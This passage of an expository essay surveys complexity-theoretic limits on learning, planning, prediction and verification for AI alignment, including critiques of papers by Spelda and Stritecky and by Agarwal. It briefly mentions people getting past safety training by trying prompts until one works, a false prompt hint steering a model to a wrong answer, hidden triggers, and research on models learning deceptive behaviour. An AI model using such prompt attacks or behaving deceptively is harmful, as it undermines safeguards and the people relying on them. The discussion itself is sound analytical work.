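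With n = 128 and τ = 0.001, each query eliminates at most a million of the 3.4 × 10³⁸ candidates, so the learner needs about 10³² queries.

Gaussian elimination can learn a parity function of 128 bits from 138 random examples. The examples give 138 linear equations in 128 unknowns, which have a unique solution with probability above 99.9 per cent, and finding it takes about two million bit operations. This is consistent with the proof that statistical-query algorithms cannot learn parities efficiently, because those algorithms use only averages over examples, while elimination adds individual examples together. A lower bound of this type shows that one family of algorithms fails, but a fast algorithm may still exist outside that family.

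Adding noise to the labels turns the problem into learning parity with noise (LPN), which closes this gap as far as anyone knows. The bound on statistical queries still applies, but we have to assume the LPN conjecture to claim that *every* efficient algorithm fails on noisy parity.

Chen and colleagues extended the unconditional result to neural networks. They used the conversion to Gaussian inputs described above to embed parity functions in ReLU networks with two hidden layers, and proved that no statistical-query learner with a polynomial number of queries and a reasonable tolerance can learn these networks. Earlier work had suggested that such a proof was impossible for networks with real-valued outputs, because if two networks almost never give the same output, a single well-chosen query can reveal a great deal about which one is present. The networks in the new proof avoid this problem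 because they all output 0 on a substantial share of inputs.

Almost every method that provably learns simpler networks fits the statistical-query model, and the theorem rules out all of those methods. Lattice reduction, a technique from codebreaking, does not fit the model and has solved some learning problems that statistical-query methods cannot, so Chen and colleagues also needed their result based on LWR. Daniely and Vardi point out that the model also does not cover stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains most networks, because that method processes training points individually.

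### Can anyone predict how many mistakes a model will make?

The results so far concern whether a learner can succeed. *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) instead addresses whether anyone can predict how often a language model will depart from a safe response.

The argument uses online learning, in which a learner receives inputs one at a time, predicts each label, and then sees the correct one. The Littlestone dimension of a class of functions is the smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee not to exceed, whatever the order of the inputs and whichever function in the class is the target. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1 to 7 and the label depends on whether a number reaches a hidden threshold between 1 and 8. An adversary can present 4 first, declare the prediction wrong, and repeat this with the thresholds that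 remain, halving them each time, to force three mistakes. A learner that predicts the label given by most of the remaining thresholds makes at most three mistakes, so the dimension is 3. In general, the dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions in the class.

Computing the dimension is hard even when the whole class is written out as a table. In *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017) proved that approximating it to within some constant factor takes more than polynomial time, assuming randomised ETH, which extends ETH to algorithms that use randomness. In *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*, Manurangsi (2022) ruled out polynomial-time approximation to within any constant factor and, under ETH or its variants, nearly any approximation better than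 always answering "one".

In Spelda and Stritecky's model, the rows of the table are tokens (the units of text a language model produces) and the columns are safe responses, with a 1 where a response contains the token. The Littlestone dimension of the set of safe responses is then the number of mistakes that the model can be guaranteed not to exceed. Since no fast algorithm approximates this number, they conclude that developers cannot predict the model's mistakes and attackers cannot predictably cause them. They call this "safety symmetry" and argue that it favours responsible developers, whose users at least get a safer model.

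The argument assumes randomised ETH, which is stronger than ETH, so both are false if the new 3SAT algorithms are correct. The part that matters here can probably be proved from a randomised form of SH instead. Manurangsi and Rubinstein's reduction divides the variables of a problem derived from a 3SAT formula of size s into about √s groups and lists every assignment to each group, producing a table of size roughly 2^√s. A polynomial-time approximation of the dimension would therefore decide satisfiability in about 2^√s steps, allowing for small changes in the exponent. This is far faster than the new algorithms, and randomised SH would rule it out. Manurangsi also has a version that does not involve satisfiability and instead assumes that nobody can efficiently detect a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

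The argument for applying the theorem to language models is much weaker than the complexity theory. The theorem concerns the hardest tables, which a reduction builds on purpose. Spelda and Stritecky suggest generating a set of safe responses with that reduction, but safety training does not use it. Their model also requires someone to write the table out. If it lists a million responses, the dimension is at most 19, so the difficulty of computing it leaves little uncertainty. The set of all possible responses is far too large to list. Computing the dimension is PSPACE-complete when the class is given as a circuit instead, but Spelda and Stritecky do not base their argument on that result.

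The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an ideal learner makes on the worst sequence of inputs, not the error rate of any actual model. A developer can estimate that rate without knowing the dimension, by sampling requests and checking the answers. An attacker doesn't need the dimension either, and can try prompts until one works, as people who break safety training already do. Manurangsi and Rubinstein warned that their theorem might not make any particular application intractable. It rules out an efficient learner that can commit to a specific mistake bound, but perhaps not an efficient learner that makes as few mistakes as the ideal one.

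The experiments add little support. Spelda and Stritecky asked a few models one question, what the hardness of computing the Littlestone dimension implies, and counted one particular sentence as the preferred answer. With the 2017 paper attached, the models began their answers with that sentence. Without it, GPT-4o gave a different but acceptable answer. When the prompt instead contained a false hint, the model followed it and answered wrongly. These results show that context affects a model's answers. They don't test whether the hardness of computing the Littlestone dimension stops anyone from predicting or causing a failure, and Spelda and Stritecky deliberately caused one with the false hint.

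### Why deep learning works anyway

Networks with far more than two hidden layers learn language, images and code in practice. This does not contradict the theorems, because PAC learning requires success on every target in the class. A class is therefore unlearnable if every efficient algorithm fails on some target in it. The targets used in the proofs are functions with a secret key built in, and nobody has shown that the regularities in ordinary text resemble them.

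Small changes to a target can make an enormous difference. Take 1,000 inputs x₁, x₂, and so on, each +1 or −1, so that multiplying them plays the role of parity. If the label is the product of ten unknown inputs, a statistical-query learner has to search among about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten. Now suppose that the label is the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …

and so on up to the same product of ten. The first term makes the label correlate with x₁ alone, which the learner finds by checking 1,000 inputs. Once it has x₁, it finds x₂ by checking which product x₁xⱼ correlates with the label, and it continues in this way. It needs at most 10,000 checks. Learning theorists call such targets staircase functions. They suggest one reason why rich data may be easier to learn from than a bare yes-or-no signal: the easy parts of the pattern lead to the hard ones.

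The size of the network also affects how hard it is to learn. Chen and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns ReLU networks of any depth, provided that they have no constant offsets, in time g(k, ε) times a polynomial in the number of inputs. Here k is the number of hidden units, and g grows very fast. Learning a small network with many inputs is therefore tractable in theory, whereas in the hardness proofs k grows with the number of inputs. The result still falls well short of explaining the networks that companies train, because k is huge for them.

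The theorems also do not prevent anyone from checking a hypothesis after training. A hypothesis with error above 0.1 has a probability below 0.01 of getting 44 fresh examples all right, so 44 held-out examples are enough to test a rule that might have taken trillions of years to find. The hardness results rule out a guarantee, before training, that the process will reach such a rule for every target in the class. They therefore give little reason to expect that a particular model will fail to learn what its developers intend. They are more relevant when someone has a motive to choose a hard target, as with the hidden triggers discussed later.

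A held-out test has the same limit as the PAC guarantee, since it covers only inputs like those in the test. According to AISI, infinitely many functions match any training set but differ elsewhere, and the biases of the optimiser, architecture and data determine which one a model learns. AISI's open questions include which choices of optimiser, architecture and data favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, and whether measures of a model's complexity during training can predict changes in its honesty. AISI also asks for a formal preference for simple hypotheses that allows both learning and planning in polynomial time, so that proofs about alignment could apply to real systems and not just to idealised ones such as Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run.

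## Can an ideally rational agent be approximated in reasonable time?

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, is an idealised method of prediction that treats every computer program as a hypothesis. It predicts the next bit of a sequence by a weighted vote among the programs that would print the bits seen so far, where a program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ). If the true source is a deterministic program of ℓ bits, the vote is wrong at most ℓ times, however long the sequence. This is because the weights total at most 1 at the start, each wrong vote removes at least half of what remains, and the true program's weight of 2^(−ℓ) is never removed.

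AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, adds decisions to Solomonoff induction. An environment ν is a program that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and a policy π chooses each action from the history so far. Leike (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, writes K(ν) for the length of the shortest description of ν. V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of π in ν. AIXI is the policy that maximises V(π, ξ), where ξ is the mixture of all computable environments ν, each weighted by 2^(−K(ν)).

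No computer can run AIXI, because no algorithm can tell which programs will ever produce another output. Hutter's time-limited version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. It needs about t · 2^l steps for each action, and for l = 100 there are about 10³⁰ programs. Other researchers have instead limited the running time of programs in the prior, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that this typically gives agents that are computable but still intractable.

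One limit on such agents requires no conjecture. For any deterministic agent that a computer can run, there is an environment that contains a copy of the agent's program, computes what the agent will do at every step, and pays a reward of 1 for the other action. The agent earns nothing, while a policy that always did the opposite would earn the maximum. The environment takes barely longer to run than the agent, so no agent with a time limit can be sure of doing well in environments with slightly more time than it has. Kosoy points out that, as a result, a realistic agent's hypotheses have to be computationally simpler than the agent. The universe contains the agent and so is more complex, which means that the agent's hypotheses don't include the true environment.

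### Weak and strong feasibility

Kosoy distinguishes two levels of computational feasibility. An algorithm is weakly feasible if its running time is polynomial in the number of hypotheses or exponential in the length of the correct one, which are roughly the same because there are 2^ℓ strings of length ℓ. An algorithm is strongly feasible if it runs in polynomial time for the full space of hypotheses, even when that space is exponentially large.

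Posterior sampling is an example of weak feasibility. Its hypotheses are usually Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of states, which the agent can observe, and a table that gives the reward for each action in each state and the probability of each next state. The algorithm starts with an explicit list of MDPs and a probability for each. It draws an MDP according to these probabilities, computes the best policy for it, follows that policy for a while, updates the probabilities and draws again. This is practical for a list of 1,000 small MDPs. But if the hypotheses are all the 40-bit programs, there are about a trillion of them, and every ten extra bits multiply the work by about a thousand.

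Learning an unknown MDP with few states is strongly feasible. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 10²⁰ possible tables of deterministic transitions. An agent that can always return to every state can identify the correct table by trying each of the 20 combinations of state and action. Random transitions require repeated trials, but the time remains polynomial in the number of states. Kosoy wrote in 2018 that guarantees of this kind were known only in such narrow settings.

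The guarantees are usually regret bounds. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent collects and the reward it would have collected had it known the environment from the start. Kosoy proposes finding out first which regret bounds are possible for an agent with unlimited computing power, then which are weakly feasible, and then which are strongly feasible. Kosoy also recommends that researchers prefer designs that look intractable in general but plausibly tractable in realistic cases, as deep learning has turned out to be.

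It makes sense to check whether an agent can get enough information to meet a guarantee before spending years on running times, because some guarantees fail for lack of information, and faster algorithms cannot fix that. Suppose that in one environment button A leads to a permanent reward and button B to a permanent loss, and that in another environment the two are swapped. No agent can have low regret in both, however fast it computes. The theorems about neural networks in the previous section also show that worst-case hardness is a poor guide to what works in practice, so rejecting an idea early because it is NP-hard might rule out something useful.

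The risk is that a guarantee applies only to an agent that can't be computed in reasonable time. The 2018 paper *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* gives an example in OLIVE, an algorithm that needs few interactions to learn even when its observations are as complicated as camera images. The paper proves that OLIVE has to solve NP-hard problems even in MDPs with a small table of states, which other algorithms handle in polynomial time. The difficulty there comes from OLIVE itself, and a different algorithm might do better. For other problems, including some where the value of each action is a weighted sum of known features, a modest number of interactions is enough to learn, but no efficient algorithm exists under standard conjectures. A regret bound for such a problem describes agents that nobody can run in reasonable time. Developers would presumably use a faster heuristic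 instead, and the proof would not cover it.

### Planning when actions cannot be undone

Irreversible actions ("traps") can rule out even weak feasibility, and posterior sampling handles them badly. Suppose an agent gives a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that pressing a button is the best move and 95 per cent to the hypothesis that it is a disaster, and only pressing the button would reveal which is true. In each round the algorithm has a 5 per cent chance of drawing the first hypothesis and pressing the button, so the chance that it does so at least once within 20 rounds is 64 per cent.

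The Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected reward averaged over the hypotheses, would not press such a button. In *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, Kosoy asked whether an efficient algorithm can at least approximate that policy when the hypotheses form a short explicit list. Kosoy later added that no efficient algorithm can if P ≠ NP.

A reduction from MAX-3SAT shows why. MAX-3SAT asks for the largest share of a formula's clauses that a single assignment can satisfy. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, we make m deterministic environments, one per clause, and tell the agent that all are equally likely. At step i the agent sets variable i to true or false. If this satisfies the clause of the environment the agent is in, the agent moves to a state that gives a total reward of 1. Otherwise it goes on to the next variable, and if it runs out of variables it ends in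 a state that gives no reward. It can't leave either final state. Each environment has only n + 2 states.

The formula φ from the first section has four clauses, so there are four environments, each with probability ¼. Here is what happens if the agent sets x to true and then, if it still has choices to make, y and z to false:

| Clause that defines the environment | x = true | y = false | z = false |
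|---|---|---|---|
| x ∨ y ∨ z | reward | | |
| ¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z | continue | reward | |
| x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z | reward | | |
| ¬x ∨ y ∨ ¬z | continue | continue | reward |

The agent wins in all four, so its expected reward is 1. If it sets z to true at the last step, it loses in the fourth environment and its expected reward is ¾.

Observing every state doesn't help the agent, because it has decisions left to make only if it has received no reward yet. Its policy amounts to one choice for each variable, which is an assignment. Randomizing these choices only averages the rewards of different assignments, so it cannot beat the best assignment. The best expected reward is therefore the largest fraction of the clauses that one assignment can satisfy, and an efficient algorithm for finding the optimal policy would also solve 3SAT.

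The problem is hard only because the agent cannot restart. If it could restart once in the same environment, it could set every variable to true and, if that failed, set every variable to false. Any clause that an assignment fails to satisfy is satisfied by the opposite assignment, so the agent would always win and planning would be trivial.

### How close can an efficient planner get?

If finding the best policy is too hard, a nearly optimal one might be good enough. The formula φ′ contains all eight possible clauses on x, y and z. Every assignment violates exactly one of them, so every policy has an expected reward of ⅞. More generally, if each clause in a formula has three different variables, an agent that tosses a coin at every step violates any given clause with probability ⅛, so its expected reward is ⅞.

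Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that are fully satisfiable from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a ⅞ + ε share of the clauses. If an efficient planner always achieved more than ⅞ + ε of the best possible expected reward, we could distinguish them by running it on the environments built from a formula. It would win more than a ⅞ + ε share of the environments if the formula was satisfiable, and at most that share if the formula was of the other kind. So no such planner exists if P ≠ NP.

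*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes what sounds like a stronger claim, that near-optimal planning is NP-hard with only a few deterministic hypotheses. "A few" has to mean a number that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, because when the transitions are deterministic and the agent sees its state, a planner can work backwards through every combination of a state and a set of remaining hypotheses. Ten hypotheses give at most 1,024 such sets, which is manageable, while 100 give about 10³⁰. Stearns and Hunt's satisfiability hypothesis (SH), which Brunner and colleagues propose as a replacement for ETH, would rule out a much faster method in general. If a planner's running time were polynomial in the number of states but only 2^(k^(1−ε)) in the number of hypotheses k, it could decide whether a formula with k clauses is satisfiable quickly enough to contradict SH.

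*Computational complexity of RL with traps* gives a bound on accuracy of order 1/k, where k is the number of hypotheses. The exact version of MAX-3SAT would give the same bound, since missing one of k clauses loses 1/k of the reward. With 1,000 hypotheses, this rules out only planners that guarantee a reward within about 0.1% of the optimum. Håstad's theorem gives a much stronger bound, because an efficient planner may have to lose nearly an eighth of the reward however many hypotheses there are.

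Kosoy responds by looking for the best approximation that an efficient algorithm can guarantee. For many NP-hard problems, researchers know or conjecture the exact ratio at which approximation becomes hard, often by assuming the unique games conjecture. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests proving something similar for Bayesian planning, with some fixed policy as a baseline. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, because an agent that tosses coins already gets seven eighths of the optimum. If we count only the improvement over coin-tossing, Håstad's theorem rules out an efficient planner that guarantees even one per cent of the possible improvement. A useful ratio for planning with traps will probably need extra assumptions about the environments.

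Kosoy also asks whether the problem is harder than NP, because good approximation results seem less likely for a PSPACE-hard problem. It is not harder for deterministic environments and a fixed number of steps, because a deterministic policy produces only one history in each environment. A list of the actions along those histories is therefore a short proof that a given expected reward is achievable. Random transitions may change this. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that maximises its result in the worst environment on a list. That problem is NP-complete if everything is deterministic, even when the agent sees its state only partially. With random transitions it is PSPACE-complete, and earlier work cited in the paper shows that this holds even when the agent sees its state fully. These results suggest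 an answer to Kosoy's question but do not settle it, because Kosoy's agent maximises an average rather than the worst-case result.

Planning is no easier under the worst-case objective, which a cautious designer might well prefer. The 2026 paper *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* also assigns one deterministic environment to each clause. The best worst-case cost is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 0.5γ³/(1 − γ) if it is not, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 this lower bound is about 3.6, so finding a policy whose worst-case cost is within 3.6 of the best is NP-hard.

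The problem can also be hard when plans are short. Brown (2022), in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, considers an agent that faces a new MDP in every round, with an adversary setting the rewards and transitions. The agent's policy can depend only on the current state and step number. By a reduction from MAX-3SAT, Brown shows that no efficient learner can guarantee that its average reward approaches that of the best fixed policy at a reasonable rate, even if each round lasts only three steps. The proof assumes that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. Earlier proofs relied on the stronger conjecture that learning parity with noise is hard, and they needed rounds with about as many steps as there are states.

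A single environment is enough to make approximation hard when the agent has no memory and sees little. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk construct one in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011). The agent goes through a formula clause by clause but sees only the name of the current variable, so it must give each variable the same value every time. It earns a reward only if that assignment satisfies the whole formula.

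### Prediction and one-way functions

Planning is only half of what AIXI does. The other half is prediction, and its feasibility depends on whether one-way functions exist.

Suppose a 2,000-bit program, including its secret key, prints a million bits of a cipher's keystream. Solomonoff induction would mispredict at most 2,000 of those bits. If the keystream is pseudorandom, every efficient predictor will get about 500,000 wrong. One-way functions are enough to build pseudorandom generators, so if they exist, no efficient predictor can match Solomonoff induction on every source that is easy to simulate.

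In 1990, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin showed that the converse also holds: without one-way functions, efficient universal prediction is possible on average. The predictor works as follows:

1. Define a function g that uses some of its random input bits to pick a program, with shorter programs more likely. It runs the program for a limited time on the remaining random bits and outputs the result.
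2. g is easy to compute. If there are no one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can invert it on typical outputs, and can even return a nearly random choice among all the inputs that fit.
3. Given the data so far, invert g to get a program and random bits that account for them.
4. Run that program a little further and use its next bit as the prediction.

This amounts to drawing a hypothesis from a time-limited version of Solomonoff's prior after updating on the data. If a program of length d generates the data, at least about a 2^(−d) share of g's outputs come from that program, so the predictor's failure rate on this source is at most about 2^d times its overall failure rate. This factor is constant for any fixed source, and a more accurate inversion can compensate for it. So, apart from technicalities about input lengths, efficient universal prediction on average is possible exactly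 when one-way functions do not exist.

Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima extended this in 2023. They showed that, without one-way functions, an efficient learner can follow a source that changes over time without prior knowledge of its distribution. They also obtained agnostic learning with the optimal number of examples. Their setting includes "Pessiland", the one of Impagliazzo's five worlds in which NP is hard on average but one-way functions do not exist. In that world, the prediction part of AIXI would be feasible, but the planning part would still be hard in environments with traps.

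The same connection appears in data compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The time-bounded version, K^t, counts only programs that print the string within t(n) steps, where n is the string's length. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard" means that for some polynomial p, no efficient randomised algorithm computes K^t correctly for more than a fraction 1 − 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. The result holds for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n with ε > 0.

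On uniformly random n-bit strings, only the exact value of K^t(x) can be hard to compute. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits, so an answer of "about n" is usually close. To get a one-way function from this hardness, let f take a length ℓ and a program of that length, run the program for t(n) steps, and return ℓ and the output. Anyone who could invert f could compute K^t(x) by looking for a program of length 1 that prints x, then one of length 2, and so on. Every string has a program only slightly longer than itself, so f produces each string often enough that an inverter that succeeds on typical outputs of f also succeeds on typical strings. Deriving the hardness from a one-way function is more difficult and uses a pseudorandom generator whose outputs make up a noticeable share of all strings.

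Later papers have connected the equivalence more closely to prediction. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) proves that one-way functions exist exactly when compressing strings to nearly their Kolmogorov complexity is hard on average for some distribution that an efficient program can sample. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) compares compression with prediction. With unlimited computing, the two are equivalent in the sense that a gambler betting on the next bit of a sequence can make money at a rate that matches how far the sequence can be compressed. The paper shows that this equivalence fails in polynomial time if one-way functions exist. In that case, a keystream has a short, fast program that generates it, but no efficient gambler can profit from betting on its bits. A bounded agent may therefore be unable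 to find or use a simple explanation even when one exists.

How much this matters for a real agent depends on what it has to predict. The hard cases, like the unlearnable networks in the previous section, have a secret key built in, and weather, markets or human conversation may be nothing like them. Most AI systems don't need to predict the next bit of a well-encrypted file, and they lose very little by treating such files as noise.

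### Restricted hypotheses and agents that study computation

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests replacing AIXI's programs with a "frugal" language for describing environments. The resulting prior should favour simple hypotheses and be rich enough for the real world, and it should be feasible to find a good policy for each hypothesis. An efficient algorithm should also be able to learn with low regret when there are no traps. A plain table of states does not meet the richness requirement, because a world of 100 objects with 10 possible conditions each has 10¹⁰⁰ states. The language therefore has to exploit structure, such as parts that do not interact or processes that run at different speeds.

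One candidate language, compositional polytope-MDPs, allows only two ways of building larger environments from smaller ones: putting non-interacting parts side by side and stacking slow processes on fast ones. A planner can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the environment's description. Proving regret bounds for the language and adding more operations without losing this efficiency are still open problems.

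Regular decision processes are another restricted class, in which a finite-state machine summarises all the relevant history. Efficient algorithms can learn them if random actions have a reasonable chance of reaching every state. A password prompt violates that condition. An agent needs about half a trillion attempts on average to guess a 40-bit password, even though the environment has a short description and no traps. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the agent lacks the information. Kosoy proposes treating the password as randomness in the environment rather than something the agent should learn, so that failing to guess it does not count against the agent. Ciphers probably need similar treatment. If one-way functions exist, a language in which efficient agents can learn everything must exclude ciphers, even though the real world contains them.

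An agent can try to avoid traps by starting from actions known to be safe and looking for more, but checking safety can itself be hard. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines a policy as safe if the agent can still return to its starting point with at least a given probability. The paper proves that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard when the agent's beliefs cover exponentially many environments in a compact form. The proof encodes a 3SAT formula so that return is possible in at least one of these environments exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Because the proof concerns whether return is possible at all, the problem may be easier for a designer who accepts only actions that are very likely to be reversible.

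Kosoy's most ambitious proposal is the metacognitive agent, which can act on the world and also run programs of its choice and observe their outputs. It has beliefs about computations as well as its surroundings. When a planning problem is too large to solve, it might estimate the result of the full calculation, run a few smaller, relevant programs, and update its estimate. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* assumes that running most programs has no irreversible harmful side effects. If so, the agent can learn about computation by trial and error even when experimenting in the outside world would be fatal.

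A possible starting point is the 1987 algorithm for learning finite automata from label queries and counterexamples. The agent can answer a label query by running a program, and it gets a counterexample whenever it makes a wrong prediction about a program. Scott Garrabrant's logical induction, an existing theory of beliefs about computations, gives guarantees only in the limit, with no useful rate of convergence. These guarantees concern the accuracy of beliefs, not the reward an agent earns.

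A metacognitive agent would still be an algorithm, so the MAX-3SAT construction applies to it too. If P ≠ NP and the agent runs in polynomial time, it falls nearly an eighth short of the Bayes-optimal reward on some lists of environments. Any guarantee must therefore use a weaker standard, such as matching the best strategy that follows from facts about computation the agent can feasibly learn. Nobody has yet proved such a guarantee for a class of environments rich enough to resemble the real world.

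## Can a neural network be proved safe on every input?

A developer who wants more assurance than a held-out test gives can examine all the weights of the finished network and ask whether any input leads to a forbidden output. An instance of this verification problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, where each set is described by linear inequalities. The answer is either a counterexample (an allowed input that produces a forbidden output) or a proof that there is none.

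In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) addressed this question for 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers that describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and advises whether to turn. They proved, for example, that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close enough and on a collision course. No number of test flights could establish this, because the inputs vary continuously. They also claimed that the general problem of finding a counterexample is NP-complete.

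### A network made from a formula

Take the first three clauses of φ, the formula from the first section:

(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y ∨ z) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z)

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) gives a simple way to turn such a formula into a network with one hidden layer. The inputs x, y and z can be any numbers from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. ReLU(a) is the larger of a and 0.

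Each variable gets two hidden units, ReLU(½ − x) and ReLU(x − ½) in the case of x. Their sum is the distance of x from ½, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Each clause gets one unit:

- ReLU(1 − x − y − z)
- ReLU(x + y − z − 1)
- ReLU(y + z − x − 1)

When every input is 0 or 1, a clause's unit equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network adds up the six variable units and subtracts the three clause units. The forbidden output is 1.5.

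| Input (x, y, z) | Sum of variable units | Sum of clause units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0, 0) | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output reaches 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause fails, so the network can produce the forbidden output exactly when the formula is satisfiable. An efficient verifier for all such networks would therefore solve 3SAT. For a formula with n variables, the output reaches n/2 if the formula is satisfiable and never exceeds n/2 − 1 if it is not, so the difficulty doesn't come from rounding. The network for φ′, the unsatisfiable formula with all eight clauses, has 14 hidden units and never outputs more than 0.5.

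Sälzer and Lange wrote their paper partly to repair two gaps in the original proof. Katz and colleagues used a different pair of units to force each input close to 0 or 1, but those units also allow every value in between, including ½. Katz and colleagues also proposed the bad input itself as the short proof that a network is unsafe, without showing that some bad input has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which hidden units are active (have a positive input). For a fixed pattern of active units, the network is linear, and linear programming finds a bad input with that pattern or rules one out in polynomial time. This proves that the problem is in NP. Checking every pattern also verifies a network with certainty, but slowly. The example above has nine units, so there are at most 512 patterns to check. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

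If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can verify every network. Under the satisfiability hypothesis, the worst case takes nearly as long as checking every activation pattern, since no algorithm can verify every network with k hidden units in 2^(k^(1−ε)) steps for any ε > 0. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even if every weight and bias is limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

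### Safe networks without short proofs

A proof of safety, unlike a counterexample, has to cover every input. For the φ′ network, we can divide the cube of inputs into eight smaller cubes, one around each corner. Each corner violates one clause, and that clause's unit keeps the output at or below 0.5 throughout the smaller cube. This proof takes eight short calculations, but the same method takes 2ⁿ calculations for n variables.

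There may be no general way to shorten a proof that a network is safe. Suppose that, in some proof system, every safe network had a proof of polynomial length that a polynomial-time algorithm could check. To prove a formula unsatisfiable, we could build its network and write down the proof that the network never outputs n/2. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof, so NP would equal coNP.

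So if NP ≠ coNP, every proof system leaves some safe networks without short proofs. P ≠ NP alone is a weaker assumption, compatible with short proofs always existing but being hard to find. Even if NP ≠ coNP, short explanations might still exist at least for networks whose good behaviour would otherwise be an extraordinary coincidence, a weaker hope discussed in the next section.

### Rice's theorem and finite networks

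Verification is harder for programs in general, and proving this requires no conjecture. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program ever prints a forbidden word. For any program P and input w, we can write a new program that silently runs P on w and then prints the forbidden word. The new program prints the word if and only if P stops on w. The checker could therefore tell whether P stops on w, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input.

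The argument from Rice's theorem requires programs that can run forever and use unlimited memory. A fixed network always finishes after the same number of steps, and checking its activation patterns one by one will eventually give the right answer, so verifying it is decidable. The same is true of a language model with a fixed context window. With 100,000 possible tokens and room for 1,000 of them, it has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full-length inputs, a finite number but far too many to check in practice. Rice's theorem becomes relevant again for an idealised agent that can store unlimited notes and reread them.

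Even there, the theorem shows only that no single algorithm can handle all programs. It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that prints "0" and stops never prints anything else.

### Two arguments that alignment cannot be certified

Two recent papers start from these theorems and reach much broader conclusions. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) concludes that no verification procedure can be at once sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (it runs in polynomial time). Its two main premises are that the systems include ReLU networks of any size, and that alignment depends on behaviour over the whole input domain, so that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system behave identically on that set.

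Agarwal's first theorem states that no sound and complete procedure is tractable if P ≠ NP. This follows for properties given by linear inequalities, as in the example above, but Agarwal states it for any non-trivial alignment property, which is too broad. Rice's theorem covers every non-trivial property of unbounded programs, but there is no equivalent theorem for fixed networks. For example, having a positive output when all the inputs are 0 is a non-trivial property, and checking it takes a single run of the network. Agarwal acknowledges that the undecidability part of the theorem does not apply to deployed language models with fixed context windows and finite precision.

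The second theorem is supposed to hold even if P = NP. A polynomial-time verifier can try only finitely many inputs, so it cannot distinguish two systems that differ only on inputs it hasn't tried. In Agarwal's example, a classifier outputs 1 whenever its input is above a threshold θ, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The verifier cannot tell a classifier with a threshold of 0.04 from one with a threshold of 0.06 unless it tests an input between the two.

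That is true for black-box access, but Agarwal's verifier receives the system itself, so it could read θ and compare it with 0.05. If P = NP, a verifier that reads the weights could check any ReLU network against linear inequalities in polynomial time, over a continuum of inputs, without testing them individually. The second barrier therefore applies to outside testers but not to developers who have the weights.

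An experiment in the same paper illustrates the difference. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output at or above 0.5 on a square of inputs. Interval bound propagation, a method that passes a range of values through each layer to get a guaranteed range for the output, certified smaller squares covering up to 49 per cent of the area but failed on those covering 64 per cent or more. It failed because its intervals ignore how the units vary together, although Agarwal takes the failure as confirmation of the impossibility result. Thirty-two units divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each. An exact method can check the corners of the pieces and either prove the property or find a violation, probably in well under a second.

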